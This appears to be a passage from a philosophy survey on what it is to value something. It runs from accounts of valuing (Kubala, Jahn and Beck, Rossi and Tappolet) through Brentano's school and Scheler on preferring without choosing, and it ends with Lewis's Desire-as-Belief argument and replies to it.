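Kubala argues that we need not suppose Rafael believes, deep down, that football is valuable, because our only grounds for attributing this belief to him would be his emotions and behaviour, and the belief would add nothing to what they already explain. People can also value such things as more than a means to relaxing. Kubala's test is whether a person would give the thing up without a sense of loss if she could relax as well in some other way. A fan of a trashy television show might be unable to name one good thing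 about it and still be upset if the network cancelled it, even though other shows would relax her more. *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen 2022) also explains the difference between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of something else in terms of a person's desires and will.

Kubala's case is weakest on Scheffler's third condition. He argues that an emotion can feel appropriate even if we don't think its object is good, as when we are angry at an insult or sad at the end of a friendship. But anger is appropriate there because the insult is bad, and sadness because the friendship was good. If Rafael thinks his disappointment is merited, we can ask what he thinks he has lost. Kubala says the cancelled show would seem to merit sadness if only because the viewer is vulnerable to it, but this is hard to distinguish from saying that the viewer would be sad.

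Still, Rafael is a familiar type, and many people would say that he values football. Allowing several kinds of valuing could soften the dispute. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* distinguishes three, and uses the term "thick valuing" for the kind that makes up and expresses a person's practical identity, roughly her conception of who she is. Rafael could value football in another sense even if he doesn't value it in this thick sense.

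In *Valuings as Sentiments* (2026), Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet object to all the definitions of valuing in terms of desire, belief, caring or a combination of these. They propose that to value something is to have a particular sentiment towards it. Philosophers usually understand a sentiment, such as love or respect, as a lasting disposition to feel a range of emotions about something. Rossi and Tappolet hold that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. This view has an advantage over one that treats valuing as a single attitude of caring, because love and respect both seem to be ways of valuing, and a chess player may respect a rival's honesty without caring much how the rival gets on. Depression is a harder case for the view, because it can take away most of what a person feels about anything.

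### Barak's depression

Jahn and Beck use depression to raise a question that most of these definitions leave open. In their example, Barak is a good partner to Abby. He works at resolving tensions, shares in her ups and downs, and gives weight to her needs when he makes decisions. Over the years he has trouble at work, loses touch with friends and develops health problems. He begins to forget what Abby needs and to react less to what happens to her, but when they discuss it he tells her that he still values their partnership. Later he becomes seriously depressed and does almost none of the things he used to do for her. He still says, sincerely, that he values the partnership.

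On what Jahn and Beck call the *surface account*, to value something is to have enough of the dispositions characteristic of valuing it. These dispositions are tendencies to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways under certain conditions. On the *layer account*, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable. This state might be a belief, as Smith thinks, or a desire about desires, as Lewis thinks. It normally causes the dispositions, which are then evidence of valuing but don't constitute it.

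On both accounts, Barak values the partnership at the start. By the time of the conversation, it is unclear whether he still values it on the surface account, because he has lost some of the dispositions and it is uncertain how many are enough. Once he is severely depressed, he no longer values it on the surface account. A layer theorist can say that he still does, and offer Barak's sincere assertion as evidence that the underlying state is still there.

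Someone might object that Barak still has the dispositions and that depression only masks them, as Yu suggests it masks desires. Jahn and Beck answer by distinguishing a disposition to give weight to Abby's needs from a disposition to give weight to them *when not depressed*. Barak has lost the first, and they think the first is what matters, though they accept that this is open to dispute. This is a large concession, because a surface theorist has to say which conditions only interrupt valuing. A man with a high fever may ignore his wife for a week, and nobody concludes that he has stopped valuing his marriage. Much of the disagreement about Barak is over whether depression is an interruption too.

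The layer theorist's answer depends on taking Barak's word. But loyalty, or the memory of having valued the partnership, might lead Barak to say sincerely that he values it even if he no longer does. Rafael sincerely denies that football is worth anything, and anyone who thinks he is wrong about his own values should be open to the possibility that Barak is wrong about his.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about belief. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to match, closely enough, a stereotype of how someone with that belief acts, thinks and feels. Suppose a teacher readily says that girls and boys can be equally good at maths, but keeps overestimating the boys and has to force herself to praise the girls. Schwitzgebel thinks there is no clear yes-or-no answer to whether she believes what she says, and that a theory of belief should reflect this. Jake Quilty-Dunn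 and Eric Mandelbaum reply that she has two stored beliefs. She draws on one when she deliberates and speaks, and the other guides how she treats her students. Their explanation goes deeper than his, but it is correct only if people really store beliefs in these two ways.

Jahn and Beck don't choose between the surface and layer accounts. They think the choice depends partly on how we want to use the concept of valuing. A layer account could better explain behaviour in terms of how the mind works. A surface account is more useful for predicting what people will do, and it encourages them to examine themselves, since they can't establish what they value just by announcing it. But someone who adopts the surface account because she thinks she values self-examination could examine herself and discover that she doesn't value it.

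The choice matters for welfare economics, which usually measures how well off people are by how far they get what they prefer. Economists need these preferences to be orderly: complete, consistent, stable and unaffected by irrelevant changes in context. Real preferences often aren't, so behavioural welfare economists try to "purify" them. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that this assumes an inner rational agent whose orderly preferences are distorted by a psychological shell, and that psychology doesn't support this picture. Johanna Thoma replied that economists can do without the inner agent. She argued that people form preferences from more basic desires, and that where those desires are too vague to settle a complete ranking, economists can accept an incomplete one.

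Jahn and Beck infer that the critics and Thoma both describe a layer account, since both place what a person values in mental states from which other processes produce her preferences. They suggest an alternative based on a proposal by Daniel Hausman. An economist could look at everything a person is disposed to do, feel and think, work out which values best fit those dispositions, and ask how the person would choose if the rest of her dispositions matched those values. The economist might then conclude that the cellist prefers to play more cello than she does. This approach doesn't require a hidden ranking, but the economist has to treat the cellist's video evenings as the exceptions even though there are 80 of them.

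### When do people say that someone "values" something?

Philosophers test these definitions against cases, mostly by consulting their own reactions, but Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder asked other people. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reproduces one of their stories, which has two versions. In the first, Jim believes he ought to advance the interests of all people equally, whatever their race, but he sometimes feels a pull the other way and ends up fostering racial discrimination. He wishes he could stop feeling this pull. In the second, Jim believes he ought to favour his own race, but he sometimes feels a pull towards treating people equally and acts on it. He wishes he could stop feeling that pull too.

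Neither Jim approves of the pull he feels or wants to feel it. On Smith's and Lewis's definitions, neither values what he is drawn towards. Participants tended to agree that the first Jim didn't value racial discrimination, but they tended to say that the second Jim *did* value racial equality.

Knobe and Roedder also gave the same story to two groups, as Kauppinen (2006) describes in *Lovers of the Good*. Susan grew up religious and became an atheist at college. She thinks premarital sex is acceptable and wants to have it with her fiancé, but feels guilty about it and would like to be rid of the guilt. Members of a Mormon Bible study group thought refraining from premarital sex was good and said Susan valued refraining. People in a Manhattan park thought refraining was neutral and said she didn't value it.

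Knobe and Roedder proposed that goodness is part of the ordinary concept of valuing, so that whether someone values a thing depends partly on whether the thing is good. Kauppinen thinks the results can be explained without this. In his view, when a person's attitudes conflict, we make sense of her by imagining a background that is charitable by our own standards. The secular readers imagine that Susan's guilt is left over from childhood, while the Mormons imagine that her new opinions come from her friends and professors. Both groups then judge what Susan values from her psychology alone, but they have imagined different psychologies for her. Kauppinen suggested testing this by asking participants about the background, for instance whether the man in the race story probably feels bad when he sees someone of any race in pain.

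Newman and colleagues offer a related explanation. They argue that people believe everyone has a good true self deep down, and count an attitude as valuing when they think it belongs to that self. In an earlier study, participants read about a man whose considered view of homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Liberals tended to see his considered view as part of his true self when it was accepting, while conservatives tended to do so when it was condemning. Newman and colleagues then ran five experiments with stories from previous research and concluded that beliefs about the true self explain the difference in what people say about valuing.

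The link between goodness and the true self has held up in a replication. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the earlier studies with 803 Americans. Participants again saw changes for the better as reflecting a person's true self more than changes for the worse. The effect size, measured as partial eta squared, was 0.20 when participants had to choose between fixed answers, compared with 0.39 in the original study of 130 people. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in answers that goes with the factor under study. Participants' own politics had a much larger effect than before, at 0.35 compared with 0.04. Lee and Feldman asked about true selves, not valuing, so their results support one step of the explanation but don't test the other.

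These findings raise a problem for Lewis, whose main example is an addict. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that we see the addict's craving as not truly his because heroin is bad, and that his own rejection of the craving plays no part in our judgment. To separate these two explanations, he describes a student who strongly desires to study one subject but thinks, on reflection, that she should study another and wishes the desire would go away. He reports that most people think the unwanted desire is *more* a part of her true self.

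This weakens the support that Lewis and Smith can draw from cases involving drugs or cruelty. It also suggests that when people say what someone else values, they partly report what they themselves think is good. It doesn't refute Lewis or Smith, who could reply that they are defining an attitude that ordinary speakers are bad at detecting.

The table below applies each definition to three people. The unwilling addict wants the drug, sees nothing good in it and wishes he didn't want it. Barak is at his most depressed. The cellist still spends 80 evenings in 100 on videos, but would like her desire to practise to be the one she acts on. Some answers depend on details that the stories leave out.

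| Valuing is... | Does the addict value the drug? | Does Barak value his partnership? | Does the cellist value the cello? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanting or taking an interest (Perry) | Yes | Only if he still has desires that depression hides | Yes, and the videos too, perhaps more |
| Desiring to desire (Lewis) | No | Yes, if he wants to want it | Yes |
| Believing valuable (Smith) | No | Yes, if he believes what he says | Yes, and the videos a little, as a way to rest |
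| Caring (Jaworska) | Perhaps, if his hopes and fears follow the supply | Apparently not, since he feels so little | Yes, if her feelings follow how the playing goes |
| Belief, emotions and reasons (Scheffler, Kolodny) | No | No, because little but the belief is left | Yes, if she has the emotions as well as the belief |
| Emotions and reasons without the belief (Kubala) | No, because he doesn't think his emotions are merited | No | Yes, and possibly the videos, whatever she says about them |
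| A sentiment (Rossi and Tappolet) | Only if his attachment to it is a sentiment | Only if the sentiment can outlast the feelings | Yes, if she loves or admires it |
| Dispositions (surface account) | Unclear: he seeks it but doesn't count it as a reason | No | In between, given the 80 evenings |
| An underlying state (layer account) | No, if the state is a belief or a second-order desire | Probably, on the evidence of his word | Probably, on the evidence of hers |

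## Can a value be recognised or ranked without wanting or choosing anything?

Franz Brentano, who taught philosophy in Vienna from the 1870s, thought that people can prefer things without choosing them. His pupils and their successors argued about how far people can prefer things without wanting them. Brentano classified mental acts by describing them as we experience them, and John Drummond's *The Intentional Structure of Emotions* summarises his three classes. In *presentations*, we have something before the mind, as when we see or imagine a horse. In *judgements*, we accept or reject what is presented. *Emotions*, which Brentano also called the class of love and hate, are all the ways in which things attract or repel us, so they include wishes, desires and decisions as well as joy and fear.

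For Brentano, choosing is one kind of preferring. A man may love both doing sums and writing, even though he can't do them at the same time. If he prefers writing, his preference is a choice only if he decides in favour of writing, and if writing is up to him and his desire can bring it about. Someone who prefers a mild winter to a hard one isn't choosing, because he doesn't decide in favour of a mild winter and can't bring one about.

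However, Brentano put preferring in the same class as desiring. He gave a reason to think we can rank things without choosing, but left open whether we can rank them without any kind of wanting.

### Ehrenfels and Meinong

Christian von Ehrenfels, one of Brentano's followers, separated feeling from desire and based value on desire. He wrote that "we ascribe 'value' to things because we desire them", and denied that we desire them because we detect some mysterious essence in them. Barry Smith, in *The Theory of Value of Christian von Ehrenfels*, explains that this was not a form of hedonism, the view that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure. For example, a man can want his remote descendants to have the chance to acquire a taste for oysters, though he won't be there to enjoy it.

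One objection is that people value things they already have and so can't desire. I value owning my coat and being alive, but I can't desire either when I know I have it. Ehrenfels therefore revised his account to say that we value what we desire *or would desire if we were not convinced that it exists*. The stronger the actual or hypothetical desire, the greater the value. A healthy man may go months without wanting health, but it has value for him because he would want it if he thought he had lost it.

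This deals with the coat, but the man values his health today, and all Ehrenfels can point to today is a fact about what the man would desire in a different situation. Ehrenfels explained that fact partly by feeling. The man is in a better state, on a scale from displeasure to pleasure, when he vividly imagines being healthy than when he vividly imagines being ill. Barry Smith stresses that Ehrenfels didn't reduce value to such feelings, because he thought that they bear on value only through desire and that desire sometimes has to come first. Still, if the difference in feeling is there all along and the desire is only hypothetical, the desire can seem unnecessary.

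Alexius Meinong, another pupil of Brentano's, instead took feelings about value as the psychological basis of value. This easily explains how people can value what they already have, since someone can be glad that she is healthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexius Meinong*, he had attended Carl Menger's lectures on economics, and his 1894 book on value extended the economists' subjective approach to values of every kind. By 1917, in *On Emotional Presentation*, Meinong had come to think that values are objects of a special kind and that some of them are impersonal.

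On Ehrenfels's account, a creature with no present or future desires could not value anything, but on Meinong's early account it could if it had feelings.

### Scheler on feeling, preferring and choosing

The German philosopher Max Scheler went further. In *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* (published in two parts, 1913 and 1916), he argued that people grasp both values and their rank in acts that are not desires. The book belongs to phenomenology, the tradition founded by Edmund Husserl, which tries to describe experience as it appears to the person who has it.

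Scheler was arguing against Kant, who held that a practical principle based on an object of desire can only be empirical, and so can't be a law for everyone. According to Brettler (1970), in *The Function of Wertfühlen in Scheler's Theory of Value*, Scheler agreed with Kant that the moral worth of the will doesn't depend on existing things and ends, but rejected his conclusion that ethics must therefore leave out particular values and deal only with the form of a law. To defend an ethics of values, Scheler needed a way of knowing them that didn't depend on desire.

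Scheler starts by distinguishing a feeling-state from the *feeling of* something. A pain is a state, which a person can suffer, endure, tolerate or even enjoy. Scheler says that the pain may stay the same while her way of feeling it changes. So feeling can be directed at something, much as seeing is, and *value-feeling* is directed at the worth of a thing. Scheler compared values to colours, which we also can't define for someone who has never seen them.

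Mulligan (2009) quotes some of Scheler's examples in *Schelers Herz*. A child senses her mother's kindness before she has any idea of "the good". We can also sense a fine moral quality in an enemy without changing our settled opinion of him. If these descriptions are right, value-feeling isn't a judgement.

We can feel the worth of two things without grasping which is higher. According to Scheler, we grasp this ranking in acts of *preferring* and *placing after*. Mulligan distinguishes two kinds of preferring. In *empirical* preferring, a person prefers one good to another, such as this soup to that one. In *a priori* preferring, she grasps that one value is higher than another, regardless of which things have those values. Scheler wasn't consistent about whether preferring rests on value-feeling or the other way round, and Mulligan cites passages on both sides.

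*Choosing* comes last and depends on preferring. Scheler distinguishes the two in a passage that the lecture handout *Material Ethics of Values* reproduces. He argues that, strictly speaking, we can choose only between actions, but we can prefer one good to another, one food to another, or good weather to bad.

He also thought there is one correct order of values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* lists them from lowest to highest as pleasure, utility, life, culture and the holy, though the handout puts utility below pleasure. People show that they have an order like this when they make sacrifices, as when someone gives up a second bowl of ice cream for her health.

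Scheler thought that higher values can be recognised by certain marks. They are more lasting, in the sense that it would be odd to say "I love you for the time being" but not to say that a bath is pleasant for the time being. They also give a deeper satisfaction. They are harder to divide, since half a roll of cloth is worth about half as much as the whole roll, but the same isn't true of a painting. Finally, they depend less on other values and on what sort of body a creature has.

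### Is preferring good weather just wishing for it?

The argument about the weather is valid and its premises are plausible, so preferring isn't the same as choosing. But in the same passage Scheler says that preferring is not a conative activity, and the argument doesn't show that. Wishing is conative, and people often wish for good weather. A critic could say that preferring sun to rain is just wishing for sun, or having a conditional desire such as "if it were up to me, I would want sun".

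How much this reply matters depends on what we wanted the weather to show. Three claims are easy to run together:

- People can rank one thing above another without choosing between them.
- They can do this without having any desire, at the time, about the things they rank.
- They can do this without even a disposition to desire one of them more than the other.

The reply doesn't affect the claim about choosing, because a wish isn't a choice. Economists can accept this claim too.

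If preferring is wishing, though, a person who prefers sun does have a present desire. The critic can draw here on Ehrenfels, who divided desire into wishing, striving and willing, according to how strongly the person feels a tendency to bring the thing about. Wishing is the weakest, and we can wish for things we can't affect. I can wish that the Athenians had acquitted Socrates, or that Beethoven had heard his Ninth Symphony. Ehrenfels thought that even in these cases I picture the event as causally connected to the world I live in, and that nobody wishes for events in a parallel universe she could have no contact with.

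But not every ranking seems to depend on a wish. Suppose a woman with good eyes and ears thinks her sight is more precious to her than her hearing. She has both and wants nothing. Drummond says he values the study of physics but has no inclination, desire or will to pursue it. The critic might suspect that he wants *other* people to study physics, but surely he could think well of physics for a moment without that desire being active.

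Rankings of the values themselves are even harder for the critic to account for. If someone finds courage a finer quality than charm, it isn't clear what she wishes for. Ehrenfels's own account says that a desire always concerns whether something exists, whether it happens or whether we possess it, and she may not be thinking about any of these. Mulligan points out that people now usually take preferring to relate a person to actions, states of affairs or outcomes, whereas Scheler takes it to relate a person to objects or values. The modern usage makes it natural to interpret any preference as a desire that something be the case.

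The critic can reply that if the woman had to lose one of her senses, she would want to keep her sight. That is probably true, but what she *would* want in an emergency is not a desire she has now, so the critic has conceded that she can rank the two without a present desire. Only the claim about dispositions is still in dispute.

That claim is much harder to establish. For almost any ranking, we can imagine a situation where the person would want the higher-ranked thing more. Scheler's defender can answer that she would want to keep her sight *because* she finds it more precious, whereas Ehrenfels would say that she finds it more precious because she would want it more. Both expect her to be disposed to want it more, so finding that disposition doesn't tell us which of them is right.

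The cellist's case somewhat supports the defender. If ranking one thing above another were just being disposed to want it more strongly, she would seem to rank the videos higher, but she says the opposite. Ehrenfels could reply that her ranking is a matter of how strongly she would want each under better conditions, perhaps when rested and thinking clearly. He would then have to say which conditions are better without defining them as the ones in which her desires match her ranking.

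A person can also rank things by value without any disposition to desire them, by learning the ranking from others. Vendrell Ferran (2021), in *Feeling as Consciousness of Value*, notes that people can know about values through testimony, or by applying a learned rule, without experiencing those values themselves. A man who is indifferent to painting could learn from critics to rank Rembrandt above his pupils, correctly every time, with no tendency to want one picture more than another. But this doesn't help Scheler, who was describing how people grasp rank at first hand.

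Scheler's writings don't settle whether someone can feel a value without wanting anything. In one place, as Mulligan reports, he says that all our dealings with the world begin with feeling and grasping value. In another he calls striving the most general foundation of our experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes him as holding that positive values entice us, which suggests that someone who feels a value may already have the beginnings of a desire.

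I think the first two claims are right and the third is unproven. The cellist can mean what she says about the cello on an evening when she has no desire to play it. It is less clear that she could mean it if she wouldn't want to play it under any circumstances.

### Emotions or value-feelings?

Whether a first-hand grasp of value comes with a disposition depends partly on what kind of state the grasp is. If we grasp that a dog is dangerous by being afraid of it, that state usually includes an urge to get away. But if we grasp the danger through a calmer feeling that comes before the fear, the urge might be separate from the grasp.

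Christine Tappolet defends Meinong's view that emotions themselves make us aware of values. (She and Rossi also propose that valuing something over the years is a sentiment, but that is a separate claim.) On the rival view, which goes back to Scheler and Dietrich von Hildebrand, a person first feels the danger and then responds to it with fear. *Value Feelings* (2023) compares an emotion to an email that brings news on Tappolet's view, and to the reply on the rival view.

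Vendrell Ferran gives several reasons for siding with Hildebrand. The same value can prompt opposite emotions, since we may admire a good thing or envy someone for it. We can notice that a decision is unfair without feeling indignant. A sad person can see that a field of flowers is cheerful. Emotions can also be inappropriate, as when someone fears a harmless spider, whereas Vendrell Ferran thinks we either grasp a value or fail to grasp it. Tappolet's side could answer some of these points by saying that people who notice unfairness calmly draw on what they learned from earlier indignation.

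Jean Moritz Müller (2021) offers a different argument, based on reasons. If Mary believes that it will rain because the sky is grey, she must first see the grey sky, and seeing it is distinct from believing that it will rain. Müller argues that, similarly, we fear a thing in light of its danger, so we must already have some awareness of the danger. He develops the point in *Knowing Value and Acknowledging Value*, where he observes that emotions can be responses to things but perceptions can't. A jury can respond to a crime with indignation, but it makes no sense to say that Maria responds to a sunset with perception. In his view, emotions are ways of *acknowledging* values that we have already grasped, and don't reveal those values to us. Someone who shrugs at a great act of courage has failed to acknowledge its value.

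Emotions may still seem to reveal something to the person who has them. *Are emotions perceptions of value?* argues that they could seem this way even if the evaluation came from outside the emotion. If so, how fear feels can't show that Tappolet is right.

Müller's argument seems to me the best on that side, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to notice a value-feeling as it occurs. But it shows only that some awareness of value comes before an emotion, and this awareness could be a belief. I might fear a bear because I have read that bears are dangerous. Vendrell Ferran replies that belief and awareness of value can each occur without the other. A person may find an insect dangerous while believing it harmless, or judge a colleague rude for interrupting without experiencing him as rude. The colleague is a decent example, but Tappolet could describe the insect case as simply fear.

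Critics complain that philosophers invented value-feelings to rescue a theory, and that nobody finds them by introspection. *Value Feelings* answers that people talk about them constantly. They say that a remark "feels wrong" or that they feel disrespected, and they can say so before they are angry. The paper compares these experiences with the feeling, on leaving home, that one has forgotten something, which is ordinary even though psychologists have a technical name for it. Vendrell Ferran adds that a value-feeling is momentary, like noticing something, and that the emotion that often follows is much easier to observe.

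That would explain why we overlook any value-feelings we have, but it isn't evidence that we have them. The way people talk is better evidence, though someone who says "it feels wrong" could instead be reporting a quick judgement or a faint unease.

Husserl took a position between the two sides. In a 1911 manuscript, he describes seeing a beautiful figure twice. It enraptures him the first time and leaves him cold the second, but he finds it equally beautiful both times. So he accepted that we can be aware of a value without having an emotion. In *Are Emotions Valueceptions or Responses to Values?*, Delamare (2023) interprets him as still holding that the original experience of a value is always emotional.

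These claims fit together if the cold experience anticipates an emotion. Husserl explained ordinary perception in a similar way. When I see the front of a house *as* a house, I expect that I would see a back if I walked round it. Likewise, when I coldly see that something is beautiful, I expect that it would move me in the right circumstances. This makes value-feelings less mysterious, because they no longer require a special faculty. On Husserl's account, recognising a value coldly does depend on a disposition, but a disposition to *feel* something. We would need further argument to show that someone who recognises the value must also be disposed to want the thing that has it.

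### Error and disagreement

If people grasp values and their rank through feeling, we might expect them to agree more than they do. Scheler accepted that feeling and preferring can mislead us. He compared this to an illusion rather than a mistaken judgement, because he thought we aren't judging when we feel or prefer. If an optical illusion makes two equal lines look different in length, we can measure them. Scheler also suggested methods for getting rid of illusory intuitions of value, but Brettler finds these methods inadequate.

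The marks of rank don't provide an independent measure either. To find out which of two values gives deeper satisfaction, a person has to consult the same feelings that may have misled her.

Hildebrand explained many errors as *value-blindness*. The handout lists three forms: total blindness, partial blindness to some values, and "subsumption-blindness", in which, roughly, a person recognises a value in general but not in a particular case. Someone with this last form might hate cruelty but fail to see that his own jokes are cruel. Hildebrand blamed pride and concupiscence (excessive desire) in particular, which implies that wanting things can prevent someone from recognising a value. Vendrell Ferran adds that moods and inherited opinions can distort value-feeling, and that the period or society people live in can make them more receptive to some values than to others.

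Scheler accepted that the value of a particular thing often varies between cultures. A cow, for example, has a different value for a Hindu than for a rancher. But he denied that the superiority of the holy to the vital varies in this way, and he thought a whole society could get the order wrong. He believed industrial society did so by preferring useful things and tools to life and living organs.

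An industrialist accused of value-blindness could reply that Scheler is blind to the value of useful things. We can settle such disputes about colour because a colour-blind person confuses cards that other people can tell apart, and we can check the cards with an instrument. Nobody has proposed a comparable test for values, so each side can accuse the other of blindness just as easily.

The phenomenologists also disagreed among themselves. Scheler placed pleasure low in the order of values, while Hildebrand denied that it was a value at all. Nicolai Hartmann's *Ethics* distinguishes a value's *height* from its *strength* and treats the realm of values as having many dimensions. He thought that realising a higher value is more admirable, but that violating a lower one is often worse, as murder is worse than a lack of generosity. These were careful thinkers who all claimed to describe what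 anyone can find in experience, so their disagreement is good evidence against a single order of values that people can plainly feel.

Disagreement about which values are higher is weaker evidence against the idea that people rank things in feeling than against the idea that they recognise the correct order. A person can rank two values wrongly, but she recognises that one is higher only if she is right. If Scheler and the industrialist each feel that the other has the order of life and usefulness upside down, at least one of them has failed to recognise which is higher. Both have still ranked the two values, and neither had to choose anything to do so.

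## Could a desire simply be a belief that something is good?

Ranking one thing above another doesn't require a choice, but it might still involve a desire, if desiring something is just believing that it is good. David Lewis began *Desire as Belief* (1988) with a case that makes this idea tempting. A philosophy department must choose between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend of one of the voters, and is sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. The voter reluctantly backs Meane because he believes it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job.

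The voter seems to be a counterexample to the view, which Lewis attributed to Hume, that only desires can move people to act. Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others cold. The voter desires both to have Neiss as a colleague, which he would enjoy, and to hire the best candidate, which he feels no enthusiasm about.

An opponent of Hume can ask what this cold desire adds to the belief that hiring Meane would be good. If it adds nothing, then perhaps a rational person desires a thing exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Lewis named this claim the *Desire-as-Belief thesis* and tried to refute it using decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The thesis is only about rational people, since weakness of will would refute it as a claim about everyone. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson credit this point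 to Ruth Weintraub.

### Numbers for belief and desire

Decision theory uses two functions to describe a person. One is P, where P(A) is her *credence* in A, meaning how strongly she believes it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). P(A | B) is her credence in A supposing that B is true, and equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). If she learns B and nothing else, her new credence in A should be her old P(A | B). This rule is called *conditionalisation*.

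V(A) is how desirable she finds A's being true. We calculate it by averaging the desirabilities of the different ways A could come true, weighting each by its probability given A. Suppose a picnic in the sun has a desirability of 1 for her and a picnic in the rain 0.2. If the chance of sun is 70%, the picnic's desirability is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

The thesis then says:

V(A) = P(A is good).

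Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so V has to be on the same scale. In this simple version, things are either good or not good, with no degrees.

### Lewis's argument

Lewis's first proof was complicated, and he gave a shorter one in *Desire as Belief II* (1996). It goes as follows:

1. Suppose the thesis is true of a rational person, so V(A) = P(A is good).
2. Learning that A is true should not change V(A). This assumption is called *Invariance*. The reason for it is that V(A) is an average over the ways A could be true, and the weights in that average already take A for granted.
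3. After learning A she is still rational, so the thesis still holds. Her credence that A is good is now her old P(A is good | A).
4. Since V(A) hasn't changed, P(A is good) = P(A is good | A).

If the last line is true, A and "A is good" are independent, so the truth of A is never evidence that A is good. This is already hard to believe. In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller imagines that John comes to a party only if he is in a good mood, and that the party will be a success if he is in a good mood. John's arrival is then evidence that it is good that he came.

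Even if someone's credences start out independent, they may not stay that way. Suppose a different voter has no idea whether Neiss will get the job or whether it would be good if he did, and sees no connection between the two. She gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4:

| | It would be good to hire Neiss | It would not be good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neiss gets the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |
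| Neiss doesn't get the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A well-informed colleague now tells her that either they will hire Neiss or they will be making a mistake, which means that at least one of "Neiss gets the job" and "it would be good to hire Neiss" is true. This rules out the bottom right cell and leaves her with a credence of 1/3 in each of the others. Her credence that hiring him would be good rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so by the thesis, V(Neiss gets the job) is 2/3. But the two cells in the top row are still equally likely, so P(good | Neiss gets the job) is still 1/2. If she then learned that he had got the job, the thesis would make its desirability 1/2. By Invariance, learning this can't change the desirability, so it must already be 1/2, which contradicts the value of 2/3 that the thesis gave it before.

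The gap can also go the other way. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, consider learning that A and "A is good" are not both true. If the voter learned this about hiring Neiss, her credence that hiring him would be good would fall to 1/3, and her credence that it would be good given that he gets the job would fall to 0. A weaker thesis, that desire and belief are nearly equal, would not allow for gaps this large.

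Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, doubts that a person could learn every proposition without learning anything else. Perhaps nobody ever learns just that A is true or good. But Huw Price has an example, retold by Piller, that raises a problem for desire as belief without anybody learning anything. Price imagines that he is Aunt Agatha's sole heir and cares only about money. Her death this year would be good for him if and only if there is no recession, because a recession would leave no fortune to inherit. Agatha would hate to die in a bear market and will try to stay alive through one.

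Suppose a recession has a probability of 1/2, and Agatha has a 20% chance of dying if there is one and a 60% chance if there isn't. Price's credence that her death would be good is 1/2, the probability that there is no recession. But if she dies, there is a 75% chance that there is no recession (0.3 out of 0.4), so the averaging rule gives V(Agatha dies) = 0.75, while the thesis gives 0.5.

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggested in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) that opponents of Hume could escape Lewis's proof by adopting causal decision theory. This theory weights outcomes by what A would bring about, whereas Lewis's V weights them by what A is evidence for. The reply works for Agatha, because her death would have no effect on the economy and so the causal calculation also gives 0.5. Williams argues that it does not work in general, because several standard formulations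 of causal decision theory still allow a version of Lewis's proof.

### Degrees of goodness

A simpler objection to the thesis doesn't rely on Invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis the desirability of saving her is close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, which would put it close to 2, but no credence can be higher than 1. To keep the thesis, you would have to be no more than 50% confident that saving Ann would be good, or no more than about 17% confident if six friends were in the water.

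The simple thesis uses one number both for how sure a person is that something is good and for how good she thinks it is. Piller contrasts being certain that a phone works half the time with thinking there is a 50% chance that it works perfectly. Allowing degrees of goodness separates the two, but Lewis had already extended his proof to degrees, again assuming Invariance.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, made a more important change. He proposed that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected goodness*. For each degree of goodness i that the world might have, we multiply i by the probability that the world is good to that degree *given A*, and add up the results:

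V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i | A).

For Agatha, if inheriting counts as 1 and not inheriting as 0, Broome's formula gives 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, as it should. It also lets saving both friends count for about twice as much as saving one. The formula gets both cases right because it is the same as the averaging rule once the degrees of goodness match the desirability of complete outcomes.

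Broome thought that both followers of Hume and their opponents should accept his thesis, though they would still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. A drawback of the thesis is that no single belief about A corresponds to the desire for A. Williams accepts that Broome's version is consistent, but thinks it is natural to want more, such as an account of how believing that giving this money to charity is good could motivate someone.

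The obvious way to treat a desire for A as a belief about how good A is would be to find a proposition, "A is good to degree i", whose probability always equals P(the world is good to degree i | A). Broome warned against this because Lewis had argued, in earlier work on conditionals, that no fixed proposition has a probability that always matches a conditional probability, except in trivial cases. Broome's own thesis may also be in trouble, because Nissan-Rozen proves in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

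### Could "good" be a moving target?

Lewis's proof treats "A is good" as the same proposition before and after the person learns something. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the proposition could change. "I am tired" expresses different propositions when different people say it, and "good" might be similar. On the old subjectivist view that "A is good" means "I approve of A", the proposition expressed depends on the speaker and her state. When the colleague's remark changes the voter's credences, it may also change which possibilities count as ones in which hiring Neiss is good. Her credence in the new proposition could then match her desire, even though her credence in the old one doesn't.

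Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. If we can pick a new proposition for each state of mind, we only need one whose probability happens to equal V(A), and it need not be the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that some serious ethical theories do make evaluations shift with the agent's state of mind. For example, many consequentialists define the right action as the one that maximises expected goodness, which depends on the agent's credences.

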